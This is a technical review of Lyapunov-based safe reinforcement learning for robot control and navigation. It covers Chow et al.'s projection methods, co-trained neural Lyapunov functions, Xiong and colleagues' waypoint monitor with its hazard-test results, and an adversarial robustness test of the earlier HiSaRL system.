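A wheeled robot chooses its speed and turning rate from continuous ranges, and it can be in infinitely many states. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to such robots in two ways.

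The first version projects the policy's parameters. It computes a change to the network's weights that would increase the reward, then adjusts that change to satisfy the Lyapunov condition. It can't check infinitely many states, so it averages the condition over states from recent runs, which lets a saving in one state offset an excess in another. Chow and colleagues show that the averaged condition is the same as CPO's cost constraint, so this version has the same weakness as CPO of controlling only a predicted average.

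The second projects each action and keeps a separate condition for every state. The network proposes an action a_prop, and a final layer returns the nearest action a that satisfies

g · (a − a_B) ≤ e,

where a_B is the baseline's action in that state and g is the rate at which expected future cost rises as the action changes. If the proposal fails the test, the layer subtracts a multiple of g from it:

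a = a_prop − μg, with μ = (g · (a_prop − a_B) − e) / ‖g‖².

(The paper prints a plus sign before the last term, which would make the violation worse.) For example, suppose the action is a speed, with a baseline of 0.2 metres per second and a proposal of 0.8. If each additional metre per second adds 0.5 to the expected cost and e is 0.2, the proposal adds 0.3, which exceeds e. Then μ is 0.4 and the robot drives at 0.6 metres per second.

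This projection is the same as in a safety filter, but the test is whether the action adds too much expected cost compared with the previous policy. The test relies on a learned estimate of that cost and on a linear approximation that is accurate only near the previous policy's action.

Chow and colleagues tested both versions on indoor navigation. Their simulated robot had two driven wheels and a laser scanner with a range of 5 metres, but no map. It had to come within 30 centimetres of a goal that was usually 5 to 10 metres away and out of sight. The cost of a collision depended on the robot's speed, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. A run counted as successful if the robot reached the goal before using up its collision allowance.

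Both Lyapunov versions succeeded more often than plain DDPG or DDPG with a multiplier. They kept this lead in a much larger building with goals up to 15 metres away, although every method did worse as the distance grew. However, all the methods, including the Lyapunov ones, finished training with an average cost above the limit, so the guarantee that holds for exact calculations did not hold for the trained networks. Chow and colleagues attribute the excess cost to errors in the learned functions, randomness in the task and a limit that was too strict.

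They then ran the action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot, a wheeled research machine, in an ordinary office. It drove 500 metres, covering 12 routes five times each, through narrow corridors and among people walking about. They report that it reliably avoided both fixed obstacles and people. It also wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. They tried no other policy on the robot, so the office runs show that this one can work outside the simulator, but not that the Lyapunov condition made it safer than another policy would have been.

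On several occasions the robot found no clear path and stayed where it was, which Chow and colleagues describe as exactly the behaviour they wanted. Their L permits this because it has to fall only by the cost that the robot incurs, whereas a Lyapunov function for stability must fall at every step until the robot reaches its goal. A robot parked outside every hazard incurs no cost, so L can stay constant and the condition holds forever. The 2018 paper assumes that every episode ends after a bounded number of steps, if necessary by a time-out. When its conditions hold exactly, L proves that the expected cost stays within the limit, but the robot with 95 clean episodes and five disastrous ones can also meet that limit.

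## Training a Lyapunov network together with the policy

Xiong and colleagues leave hazards out of training. Their policy learns only to reach a goal, and a second network learns a Lyapunov function V for stability rather than cumulative cost. Their monitor later uses the level sets of V to estimate how far the robot might stray on its way to a goal, so errors in V lead to errors in that estimate.

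### Earlier Lyapunov networks

The first Lyapunov networks were trained for fixed policies. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) look for the largest region of attraction of a given policy. Their network maps the state, measured from the goal, to a list of numbers and returns the sum of their squares, V, which is never negative. Each layer is restricted so that only a zero input gives a zero output. V is therefore zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights, and training only has to meet the third condition, that V falls. The program labels a sampled state as safe if the policy brings the system back to the goal from it, and adjusts V until one of its level sets separates the safe states from the unsafe ones.

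Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained the controller together with the Lyapunov function V, using the system's equations of motion. A learner adjusts both functions to reduce their violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. A constraint solver, called the falsifier, then searches the whole region for states that still violate the conditions and adds any it finds to the samples. When it finds none, the conditions hold throughout the region, except possibly in a small ball around the goal that the search skips for numerical reasons. For an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright, this produced a V that was valid for all states within distance 6 of the goal. The V from a standard polynomial method was valid in an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2.

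*Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) warns that because the search skips the ball, it can accept a false certificate along with a controller that fails to stabilise the system. The search also becomes much slower as systems grow. It took over 700 times as long for a two-link robot with four state variables as for the pendulum with two.

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, trained V alongside a PPO policy without using the equations of motion. Their method, POLYC, fits V to steps the system has taken and lowers the advantage of actions after which V rises. Xiong and colleagues do not cite this work, and they describe *Neural Lyapunov Control* as fitting V to a fixed controller, although it trains both. Co-training was therefore less new in 2022 than their paper suggests. Xiong and colleagues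 added a network that predicts V after an action, and a navigation monitor that uses V.

### The Lyapunov risk

To train V, Xiong and colleagues use the loss from *Neural Lyapunov Control*, called the Lyapunov risk. It is the average over sampled steps of

V(s_o)² + max(0, −V(s_t)) + max(0, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)).

Each term penalises violations of one Lyapunov condition. If V is 0.1 at the goal state s_o, the first term is 0.01. The second term is 0.2 where V is −0.2, and zero where V is positive. The third term is 0.03 if V rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in one step, and zero if V falls.

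Chang, Roohi and Gao needed the equations of motion to calculate how fast V changes. Here the program subtracts V at one observed state from V at the next. The observed s_{t+1} already reflects friction, motor delays and the rest of the dynamics, so the program needs no model of them. However, it learns about V only at states the robot visits.

V receives the same goal-centred input as the policy, so its zero is at whichever goal the monitor sets. If the goal moves 3 metres east, V and its level sets move with it.

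Training without hazards allows one V to be used on any map, because a policy that only heads for its goal moves in much the same way everywhere. If the policy had learned to detour around obstacles, it would move differently on every map, and V would have to describe all those movements. After training, the monitor can compare V's level sets with the hazards on a given map. The designer also doesn't have to choose a penalty for hazards, which could teach the robot to stand still. However, the policy cannot avoid hazards on its own.

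### Predicting V after an action

The Lyapunov risk fits V to the policy but does not change the policy. To improve the policy, the program has to know how a different action would have changed V(s_{t+1}), and without a model it cannot compute the state that an untried action would lead to. Xiong and colleagues therefore train a second network, the Lyapunov Q function Q_V(s, a), to predict V at the next state. Its loss is the size of the error

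Q_V(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}),

and V stays fixed while Q_V learns. For the simulated quadruped, Q_V predicts one number, whereas a model of the dynamics would have to predict all 58 numbers in the next state. Unlike the reward critic Q, it looks only one step ahead. Xiong and colleagues call V and Q_V together a twin neural Lyapunov function.

The policy then minimises the average of

−Q(s, π(s)) + α Q_V(s, π(s)),

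where the weight α sets the influence of the Lyapunov term. V(s_t) does not depend on the action, so a lower V(s_{t+1}) always means a larger fall. Suppose one action has Q = 2.0 and a predicted V of 0.5, and another has Q = 1.9 and a predicted V of 0.3. With α = 0 the first action is better. Once α exceeds 0.5, the second is better, because its lower V outweighs the lost reward.

This loss keeps rewarding larger decreases in V, whereas POLYC stops once V is decreasing at all. The effect of α therefore depends on the scale of V, which the Lyapunov risk does not determine. If V is a Lyapunov function, so is 10V, and replacing V with 10V has the same effect on the policy as multiplying α by ten.

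One round of training goes as follows:

1. The robot moves under a slowly changing copy of the policy, and the program stores the transitions.
2. The program draws a batch of transitions and updates the reward critic Q as in DDPG.
3. It adjusts V to reduce the Lyapunov risk, and Q_V to predict V(s_{t+1}) better.
4. It adjusts the policy to reduce the policy loss, using the slow copies of Q and Q_V.
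5. It moves the weights θ′ of every slow copy a little toward the current weights θ: θ′ ← (1 − τ)θ′ + τθ.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat many times before the robot moves again. The slow copies, which DDPG calls target networks, matter more here than in plain DDPG because V depends on the policy, Q_V depends on V, and the policy depends on Q_V. With τ = 0.005, a copy needs about 139 updates to get halfway to a network that has stopped changing. V has no copy because the policy never uses it directly.

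Training on stored transitions can distort V. The change from V(s_t) to V(s_{t+1}) reflects the policy that chose a_t, and the Lyapunov risk requires V to decrease along that policy's steps even if it was an early, poor one. Chang and Gao note that their method therefore needs data from the current policy, which makes it inefficient. The algorithm in Xiong and colleagues' paper samples from a replay buffer but does not specify how long old transitions stay in it.

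*Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) gives the Lyapunov function the action as a second input, so that it can learn from transitions collected under earlier policies. The method requires V(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})) to be lower than V(s_t, a_t). The stored transition supplies the old action, and the current policy is used only to choose the next one. Gill and Constantiescu added this function to soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns from stored transitions and also rewards varied actions. In ten training runs on a pendulum, the combination learned faster than SAC, PPO and POLYC and reached the highest reward. Its V also rose at fewer points along test runs than POLYC's.

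### A function equal to zero everywhere

The Lyapunov risk, as printed, is minimized when V is zero everywhere, because all three terms are then zero. But this function proves nothing, since every state satisfies V < C for any positive C. A nearly flat function gives almost as low a loss. Multiplying V by 0.001 makes every rise and every negative value a thousand times smaller without making the policy any more stable.

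Xiong and colleagues' paper mentions no margin or extra term to keep V from becoming zero everywhere, and the instructions for Xiong's code, *Neural Lyapunov Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do not describe the loss. Their test results show that training did not produce the zero function, which would have failed on every transition because the test requires V to be strictly positive and strictly falling. This is probably because the random starting weights give V some shape, and the second and third terms of the loss stop changing V once it is positive and falling. Still, nothing in the loss prevents V from becoming flat.

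The simplest remedy is to require V to fall at a rate of at least some margin μ, as Gill and Constantiescu do. The third term becomes max(0, ΔV/Δt + μ), where ΔV is the change in V over a step of length Δt. The zero function then has a loss of μ at every sample. For the robot that multiplies its position p by 0.8 at each step, V = p² falls by 0.36p², so it meets a margin of 0.01 per step only where |p| is at least about 0.167. No V can meet the margin at the goal, where V is already at its minimum, so Gill and Constantiescu train with the margin and check stability without it.

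Another option is to prescribe how much V should fall. Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022), in *HiSaRL*, do this with a loss whose intended condition appears to be

V(x_t) · (V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t)) = −‖x_t‖²,

where x is the state measured from the goal. (The paper prints the opposite sign, which would make a positive V rise.) For the shrinking robot, V = 2.236|p| satisfies this exactly. At p = 0.5, V falls from 1.118 to 0.894, and 1.118 times −0.224 is −0.25. The zero function misses the condition by ‖x_t‖², and the condition also fixes the scale of V.

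The network's structure can also exclude the zero function, as Richards and colleagues' sum of squares does. *PolarNet* (2026) goes further with a network that can have only one critical point, which rules out flat areas and false minima. Requiring only that V be positive still allows a flat function. In *Neural Lyapunov Function Approximation with Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, McCutcheon, Gharesifard and Fallah (2025) keep V above zero by taking the absolute value of the network's output and adding a small constant c. V can still equal c everywhere, which gives a loss of c², the lowest this network can reach.

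*Neural Lyapunov Control* guards against the zero function in two ways. Its falsifier rejects any V that is zero or negative at some state outside a small ball around the origin. Chang, Roohi and Gao also subtract a multiple of V from the loss to enlarge the region of attraction, which favors a larger V over zero.

### Using the reward critic instead

A reward critic cannot collapse to zero in this way because it has to match rewards the robot received, so some methods use it as the Lyapunov function. Suppose the robot receives a penalty at each step that is positive everywhere except at the goal, where it is zero, and let J(s) be the total penalty still to come from state s. Each step lowers J by the penalty just received, so J falls until the robot reaches the goal. In the example where p shrinks at each step, a penalty of p² per step gives J = 2.78p².

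Discounting breaks this argument. With a discount factor γ, the change in J over one step is

J(s_{t+1}) − J(s_t) = (1 − γ)J(s_{t+1}) − c(s_t).

The first term on the right is a weighted average of future costs. J therefore rises whenever that average exceeds the present cost, for example when a robot has to back away from its goal before it can reach it. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* notes that a strict decrease at every step is hard to obtain for learned policies. It shows that for linear systems with quadratic costs, adding a correction term to the critic produces a valid Lyapunov function.

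Building a Lyapunov function from a critic requires a task with a suitable cost. Chang and Gao compared POLYC with LAC, an earlier method that builds its Lyapunov function this way. LAC could not handle two simulated walking robots whose task was to run as fast as possible, because speed is not a distance to a goal state. POLYC could still train a separate Lyapunov function for keeping the body upright.

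Papers disagree on how much a separate V adds. *MSACL* (2025) criticises standard algorithms such as DDPG, PPO and SAC for treating stability as a by-product of reward. But *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) proves that REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods, already moves a policy toward stability if the cost itself can serve as the Lyapunov function. REINFORCE does not provide conditions that guarantee the resulting policy is stable, so the paper supplies them. Xiong and colleagues' reward is close to the case where the cost serves as the Lyapunov function, because it equals the decrease in distance to the goal at each step. It therefore pushes the policy in much the same direction as their Lyapunov term.

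*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) constrains the critic directly while the system runs. The controller adjusts the critic's weights, within limits, so that the critic's value keeps falling whenever the constraints allow it. The method requires known equations of motion, and its test system, a pole balanced on a cart, is far simpler than a quadruped.

### How often the conditions hold

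Xiong and colleagues trained four simulated robots: a sweeping robot with only two state variables, the Point and Car robots from Safety Gym, and the quadruped. They compared their method with PPO and with TD3, a refinement of DDPG that uses two reward critics. On all four robots, co-training reached a higher reward in fewer steps, and the reward then fluctuated less. They attribute this to the extra training signal from Q_V. Their training scripts are in a folder called lyapunov_td3, which suggests that they built on TD3 rather than DDPG. If so, the TD3 curves show roughly what happens without the Lyapunov term, which supports their explanation.

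They then sampled 100,000 transitions per robot under the trained policy and counted those in which V was positive and fell. For comparison, they fitted V after the policy had finished training. The last column of the table is the co-trained failure rate multiplied by the average number of steps the robot later needed to cross the smallest test map.

| Robot | Conditions hold, co-trained | Conditions hold, fitted afterwards | Steps per run | Failing transitions per run, co-trained |
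|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 99.67% | 99.42% | 235 | 0.8 |
| Point | 98.97% | 96.77% | 522 | 5.4 |
| Car | 97.06% | 94.54% | 417 | 12.3 |
| Quadruped | 97.59% | 93.47% | 252 | 6.1 |

Co-training removed between 43% and 68% of the failures, but a 417-step run of the car still contains about 12 transitions that violate a condition. Each rise in V breaks the argument that the robot cannot leave its level set. If the boundary is at V = 0.25, a rise from 0.24 to 0.26 takes the robot outside, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 does no harm if V soon falls again. The violation rates do not distinguish these cases because they don't include the size or location of each violation.

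The advantage of co-training over fitting V afterwards is also less certain than it appears from the table. In *HiSaRL*, Xiong and colleagues fitted V to a finished TD3 policy for a sweeping robot and tested it on 200,000 transitions. Across five networks, violations averaged 0.07% and never exceeded 0.3%, compared with 0.33% for the co-trained sweeping robot. The two set-ups may differ, but a well-fitted V can evidently match a co-trained one on a simple robot. The later paper cites both *HiSaRL* and *Neural Lyapunov Control* for its comparison and does not specify which loss it used.

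All these transitions come from states that the trained policy normally visits. A robot that slips or is pushed may end up in other states, where V has had little training. McCutcheon and colleagues address this with SACLA, which gives the policy a bonus for visiting states where V violates its conditions. POLYC and the loss from Xiong and colleagues instead push the policy away from such states. SACLA also learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to predict what the current policy would do from stored states.

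To test V, McCutcheon and colleagues spread 5,000 points around the goal and used the learned model to predict whether V would fall from each. For a simulated robot arm reaching for a target, V fell at 89% of points with SACLA, 77% with POLYC and 80% with plain SAC. For a pendulum, the figures were 86%, 71% and 61% respectively. They ran POLYC inside their own SAC-based program rather than with PPO, so the original method may perform better than these scores suggest. Even the best of these rates is well below those in the table, which suggests that testing V only along a policy's usual path can make it look better than it is.

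### When the conditions fail on a small set

Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018) prove in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* that a continuous-time system can be stable even if V violates the decrease condition in some states. Their conditions apply to the shell of states around the goal where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. In most of the shell, V must fall at a rate greater than aV, for some positive a. V may fall more slowly or even rise in the remaining "bad" patches, but each connected patch must have a volume no greater than a small limit ε. The system must also keep moving everywhere in the shell, and V may never rise as fast as ac₁.

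The proof uses the smoothness of V's rate of change from state to state. If V rises at one state, every state within a certain radius must belong to the same bad patch. As the system moves through the patch, the tube of that radius around its path must therefore also lie inside the patch. The tube's volume grows with the distance travelled, but the patch has a volume of at most ε, so the system soon has to leave. V can rise only by an amount proportional to ε before it starts to fall again.

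A system that starts slightly inside the outer boundary V = c₂ therefore never crosses it, and eventually stays in a region slightly larger than V ≤ c₁. The theorem does not prove that the system reaches the goal exactly, but a monitor mainly needs the guarantee that the robot stays inside the outer boundary.

The rates in the table are not enough to apply this theorem, because they give a share of sampled transitions, whereas the theorem limits the volume of each patch. The car's 2.94% could come from thousands of tiny patches or from one large one. Under the theorem, transitions in which V falls too slowly would also count as bad. High dimensions make the requirement much harder to meet, because the safety margin at each boundary is the steepest slope of V times the radius of a ball with volume ε. With ε equal to one millionth, that radius is 0.0006 in two dimensions but 0.79 in the car's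 26. For the quadruped, each footfall also changes the velocities almost instantly, which fits poorly with the assumption of smooth motion.

Chang and Gao apply the theorem by dividing the state space into small cells and checking the change in V at the centre of each. For the pendulum, they found a level set of POLYC's V that contained only a few scattered violations near the goal. When they fitted V to a plain PPO policy, violations were so common that they found no such region. They also report a region for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors and 12 state variables. A grid with 100 cells per variable would need 10,000 cells for the pendulum but 10²⁴ for the quadrotor, so the check cannot cover the drone's full state space at that resolution.

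Chang and Gao tested whether a region of attraction helps in practice, using a simulated car that had to follow a path. Every method learned to follow the training path. POLYC also tracked well on a path the car had not seen, which they attribute to its region of attraction. LAC's function had no region that met the almost-Lyapunov conditions.

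## A monitor that chooses waypoints for four simulated robots

The policy that Xiong and colleagues trained cannot avoid hazards on its own, so it needs a planner to supply a route and a monitor to keep the robot close enough to that route. The planner, a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), picks random points on the floor plan and grows a tree of line segments toward them from the robot's starting position, keeping only segments that touch no hazard. Once a branch reaches the goal, a shortest-path search through the tree returns a list of points called waypoints.

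The path is clear of hazards, but the robot may not be able to follow it, because RRT ignores how the robot moves. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that swings wide on a U-turn too sharp for it and may hit something the planned path avoided. Their monitor therefore estimates the area the robot could stray into on its way to each possible target, and gives the policy only targets for which that whole area is clear.

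### Choosing the next target

At every time step the monitor tries a series of targets on the line from one waypoint g₁ to the next waypoint g₂:

target i = g₁ + iδ(g₂ − g₁), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

With δ = 0.1 there are ten candidates. For each one, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes V(s_t), the Lyapunov function at the robot's current state, with the goal set to the candidate.
2. It takes the level set of all states s with V(s) ≤ V(s_t), which is the smallest region of attraction that contains the robot.
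3. It draws a circle on the floor plan, centred on the candidate, that encloses every position in that region.
4. It rejects the candidate if the circle touches a hazard.

The monitor gives the policy the remaining candidate with the largest circle. Small circles usually belong to targets close to the robot, and a robot given only close targets moves slowly.

Once the monitor has found an acceptable target, it should always have at least one. V falls while the robot heads for that target, so the region around the target shrinks and stays clear of hazards. The argument fails if V rises or if no target is acceptable at the start. The paper does not specify what the robot does in those cases.

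Choosing by circle size alone also does not favour progress. Suppose the waypoints are at 0 and 1 metre and the robot is at 0.7. A target at 0.1 is 0.6 metres behind the robot, and the waypoint at 1 is 0.3 metres ahead. If circles grow with distance and both are clear, the rule as printed picks the target behind because its circle is larger. The monitored robots did reach their goals, so the program presumably contains a rule that prevents this. *Robust and Safe Autonomous Navigation for Systems with Learned SE(3) Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022), which learns a robot's equations of motion from data, avoids the problem by computing a safe ball around the current target and moving the target toward the farthest point of the path inside that ball.

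### Searching for the radius

The radius of the circle is the largest distance from the target at which any state in the region lies. V is a neural network, so there is no formula for this distance, and Xiong and colleagues search for it. For a region V(s) < C, they look for the state s that maximises

‖d(s)‖ + β · min(C − V(s), 0),

where d(s) is the vector from the robot's position to the target and β is a large constant. Inside the region the second term is zero, so the search moves outward. Outside the region the second term is negative and pushes the search back.

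For the robot on a line with V = p², C = 0.25 and β = 10, the expression equals 0.4 at p = 0.4 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, but drops to 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5 at p = 0.6. The maximum is at the edge of the region, so the radius is 0.5. If β were only 0.5, the maximum would lie outside the region at p = 1, and the search would return a radius of 1, which is safe but larger than necessary.

For the quadruped, the search has to vary all 58 numbers in the state, because the farthest position may occur only at a particular speed or leg posture. The program starts from a batch of random states and improves each one by following the gradient. This takes too long to repeat for every candidate at every step, so the program does it in advance for a list of levels C and stores the radii in a lookup table. The table depends on V but not on the map, so one table works for every map. While the robot moves, each candidate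 requires only one evaluation of V and one lookup.

### Why rounding up is safe

V(s_t) usually falls between two levels in the table, and the monitor then uses the higher one, C. Xiong and colleagues prove that the resulting circle is large enough. Since V(s_t) ≤ C, every state with V(s) ≤ V(s_t) also satisfies V(s) ≤ C. The farthest state in the robot's own region is therefore also in the region for C, so the radius stored for C is at least as large as the one the robot needs.

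Suppose the table gives radii of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 metres for levels 0.5, 1 and 2. A target with V = 0.8 gets the radius for level 1, which is 0.6 metres, so the monitor accepts it if the nearest hazard is 0.7 metres away. A target with V = 1.3 gets 1.1 metres, so the monitor rejects it if the nearest hazard is 0.9 metres away. The exact radius for V = 1.3 is between 0.6 and 1.1 metres, so this rejection may be unnecessary. A finer table would reduce unnecessary rejections. A target with V = 2.4 is above the table's highest level, and the theorem does not cover it.

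The theorem assumes that the stored radii are correct, but the gradient search cannot ensure this. Each state the search finds in the region gives a lower bound on the radius, but the circle must enclose every state in the region, including those the search missed. Suppose the region for V ≤ 0.8 has a narrow lobe that reaches 0.75 metres from the target, and every search for level 1 stopped at 0.6 metres. The monitor would accept the target with the hazard at 0.7 metres, although the region extends past it. More starting points make such a miss less likely. The circle also covers much of the floor outside the region, but this margin does not help in the direction of the lobe.

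When the equations of motion are known, one can compute an upper bound instead. Li, Duong and Atanasov (2020), in *Safe Robot Navigation in Cluttered Environments*, use a reference governor, a virtual point that moves along the path while the robot's controller steers toward it. They use the equations and a limit on outside disturbances to compute an ellipsoid that the robot provably cannot leave while the point stays still. The point slows down when the ellipsoid comes close to the edge of the free space and speeds up when there is room. Li and colleagues credit Arslan and Koditschek's earlier governor with the idea of regulating the point's motion by the size of a Lyapunov region. The monitor of Xiong and colleagues works in much the same way but uses a learned V, so it can handle a quadruped whose equations of motion are unknown, although the radius it computes is an estimate rather than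 a bound.

### Tests with up to 128 hazards

Xiong and colleagues tested the monitor on the four robots they had trained: the sweeping robot, the point, the car and the quadruped. Each robot had to cross a square map from the lower left corner to the upper right. The maps measured 4, 8 and 16 units a side and contained 8, 32 and 128 hazards, placed at random for every run. An episode ended when the robot entered a hazard, or otherwise after 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 steps, depending on the map. All three maps have one hazard for every two square units, so the larger maps make the trip longer without packing the hazards more densely.

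The comparison included two other policies. One was a TD3 policy with a penalty for hazards in its reward, and the other was trained with CPO, which limits expected cost. Both observed the directions and distances of the eight nearest hazards and had to learn to avoid them. A second version of each policy followed waypoints from the same planner. Each cell in the table covers 400 episodes, 100 for each of the four robots. The first number is how many episodes ended in a hazard, and the second is how many reached the goal. The remaining episodes ran out of time.

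| Method | 8 hazards | 32 hazards | 128 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 150 / 229 | 158 / 77 | 185 / 14 |
| Penalty, with planner | 94 / 281 | 217 / 133 | 270 / 36 |
| CPO | 38 / 82 | 49 / 48 | 72 / 17 |
| CPO, with planner | 107 / 94 | 165 / 61 | 214 / 14 |
| Lyapunov monitor, with planner | 10 / 390 | 10 / 390 | 19 / 381 |

Depending on the robot and map, monitored robots entered a hazard in 0 to 8% of episodes and reached the goal in 92 to 100%. None ran out of time. Adding the planner alone to the other policies helped the penalty-trained robots on the smallest map but increased CPO's violations on every map. Xiong and colleagues suggest that waypoints lead the robot through more of the map and so past more hazards.

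A low violation rate may just mean that the robot hardly got anywhere. With 32 hazards, the penalty-trained quadruped without a planner and the monitored quadruped each entered a hazard in 4 of 100 episodes. The monitored quadruped reached the goal in all of its other 96 episodes, while the penalty-trained one ran out of time in all of its other 96. As the maps grow, the penalty-trained point robot's violations fall from 66% to 9%, but its arrivals also fall, from 25% to none. Dividing violations by arrivals partly corrects for this. On the largest map, CPO without the planner had about 4 violations per arrival and the penalty policy about 13, while the monitored robots had one violation for every 20 arrivals.

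The monitor usually makes trips longer. Compared with the penalty-trained policy following the same planner, the sweeping robot needed 14 to 16% more steps to reach the goal, the point robot 14 to 30% more, and the quadruped 74 to 114% more, while the car needed 5 to 6% fewer. Xiong and colleagues attribute the delays to narrow gaps, where only small circles fit and the robot advances in short moves. These step counts are averages over successful trips only. On the largest map, the penalty-trained car with the planner succeeded twice in 100 episodes, quite possibly on easy layouts, so the comparison is most informative on the smallest map. RRT's paths are also longer than necessary. The published code includes RRT*, which keeps shortening its path, but Xiong and colleagues leave the choice of planner to future work.

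### How much of the difference is due to the monitor

The gap between the monitored robots and the others is large, but the experiment does not isolate its cause. It lacks an obvious test, in which the co-trained policy follows the planner's waypoints without the monitor. That policy only has to reach its target, so it may follow waypoints better than a policy that also has to react to eight nearby hazards. This difference alone could explain some of the improvement in the table.

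The monitor also has more information than the other policies. It checks its circles against a complete and exact map, while the penalty-trained and CPO policies observe eight hazards and have to learn how to respond to them. It's reasonable for a robot with a map to use it, but the other methods were designed for robots without one, and the table doesn't show how the monitor would perform with the same eight observations. The scoring is also stricter than CPO's limit on average cost, because a single step in a hazard counts as a failure.

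A later test suggests that Xiong and colleagues' CPO policies were unusually inactive. In *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024) ran the monitor and CPO on the same kinds of robot, again with 8 hazards on a map 4 metres a side. Their CPO policies reached the goal in 60% of episodes for the point robot, 62% for the car and 65% for the quadruped, compared with 7%, 0% and 0% in Xiong and colleagues' test. They also collided more often, in 28 to 33% of episodes. CPO's results therefore depend heavily on how the reward and training are set up. The monitor's results were much more consistent across the two tests. In the new one, the monitored robots reached the goal in 93 to 100% of episodes and collided in 0 to 7.5%. This evidence is useful because Angulo and colleagues were promoting their own method, SPEIS, and had no reason to favour the monitor.

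### Why monitored robots still enter hazards

No monitored robot could have entered a hazard if V fell at every step, the radii were correct and every chosen circle was clear. But 39 of the 1,200 monitored episodes ended in a hazard, so at least one of these assumptions failed in each of those episodes. Xiong and colleagues write that the monitor guides robots "heuristically", which fits these results better than the paper's references to a safety guarantee.

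The Lyapunov conditions failed on 0.3 to 2.9% of sampled transitions, but the robots with the most failures did not have the most violations. The car had the highest share of failing transitions but only 2 violations in 300 episodes. The point robot failed on about a third as many transitions and had 15 violations. The quadruped had 17 and the sweeping robot 5. Where V rises, and by how much, evidently matters more than how often it rises. Understated radii or moments without an acceptable target may also explain some of the violations, but the paper does not analyse them individually.

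Xiong and colleagues counted the failing transitions while the trained policy drove on an empty floor. Under the monitor, however, the goal can move at every step, so the robot may be moving at full speed when it gets a new target off to one side. If such states were rare in training, V could be less accurate there than the sampled rates suggest.

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* offers a partial remedy by training the policy and certificate with a loss that covers several future steps, which gives larger certified regions of attraction than the classical condition. A monitor could not use such a function without changes, though. If V rises for a few steps before it falls, the robot may leave its level set during those steps, so the circle must be large enough to cover that excursion.

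One hundred episodes also leave considerable uncertainty about the true violation rates. The car had no violations with 8 hazards, but a robot that enters a hazard in 3% of its trips would still complete 100 clean trips about one time in twenty. For the quadruped on the largest map, 8 violations in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 4 to 15%. A delivery robot that makes 50 trips a day at a violation rate of 3% would enter a hazard more than once a day on average.

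The region of attraction can be certified before the monitor uses it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recommends some form of certification for any neural estimate of such a region used in a safety monitor. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, certify a region for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The region is for a conventional path-following controller, which takes over when the learned controller risks taking the robot outside it. The researchers first prove that neighbouring trajectories converge within a small core region. They then compute sets that enclose all the robot's possible future states, and add the starting states from which the robot is certain to reach the core.

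They repeat this for different ranges of operating conditions, and during operation the monitor assembles the region that fits the current situation. This takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. On a physical robot, the monitor protected a controller trained by imitation. However, the proof requires known equations and covers only two state variables, the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. Xiong and colleagues' car has 26 variables, and the quadruped has 58.

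### The earlier system under attack

Xiong and colleagues built a simpler monitor for *HiSaRL*, their earlier system for a sweeping robot. *HiSaRL* also has a planner, a learned policy and a Lyapunov function, but its regions of attraction have a fixed size and sit around the waypoints. The planner rules out waypoints whose region contains an obstacle. (The paper adds minus infinity to the estimated remaining distance for these waypoints, which would make the search prefer them. It should add plus infinity.) Neighbouring regions overlap, and the robot is supposed to pass from one to the next.

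The robot heads for the next waypoint as long as it is inside the region around that waypoint or around the last one. If it leaves the last region before entering the next, the monitor sends it back toward the last waypoint. The monitor therefore corrects the robot only after it has left the area that the planner checked. As printed, the rule also turns the robot back for only one step, after which the robot heads for the next waypoint again even if it is still outside. The later monitor sets the region's level to the value of V at the robot's state, so the region always contains the robot.

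Unlike the later paper, *HiSaRL* compares violations with and without the monitor. Slides by Xiong and colleagues chart them over 1,000 simulations on four tasks: flight, the sweeping robot, merging into a lane and changing lanes. The slides report a significant improvement. *HiSaRL* also allows for outdated maps. If an obstacle on the map is no longer there, for instance, a second learned policy adjusts the waypoints using the last second of laser readings.

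In the most demanding tests, an attacker tried to push the robot off its path as it drove between cats. The robot would hit a cat if it strayed more than 30 centimetres. Xiong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the weights of both the policy and the Lyapunov function, V. The attacker also learned a model of the robot's motion and used it to compute the noise that would push the robot farthest from its path. In some runs, it separately altered the input to V to keep V's output low, so that the monitor would not intervene. The researchers ran 100 experiments for each combination of noise level and attack frequency.

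When the attacker altered only the policy's input, the robot never strayed more than 15 centimetres. When the attacker also altered the Lyapunov function's input, the deviations were much larger, and the first collision came with 4 centimetres of noise on 60% of the steps. Attacks on the robot's actions first caused a collision with noise of 4 (the largest possible action is 5), also on 60% of the steps. More noise sometimes reduced the deviation because it made the monitor turn the robot back more often.

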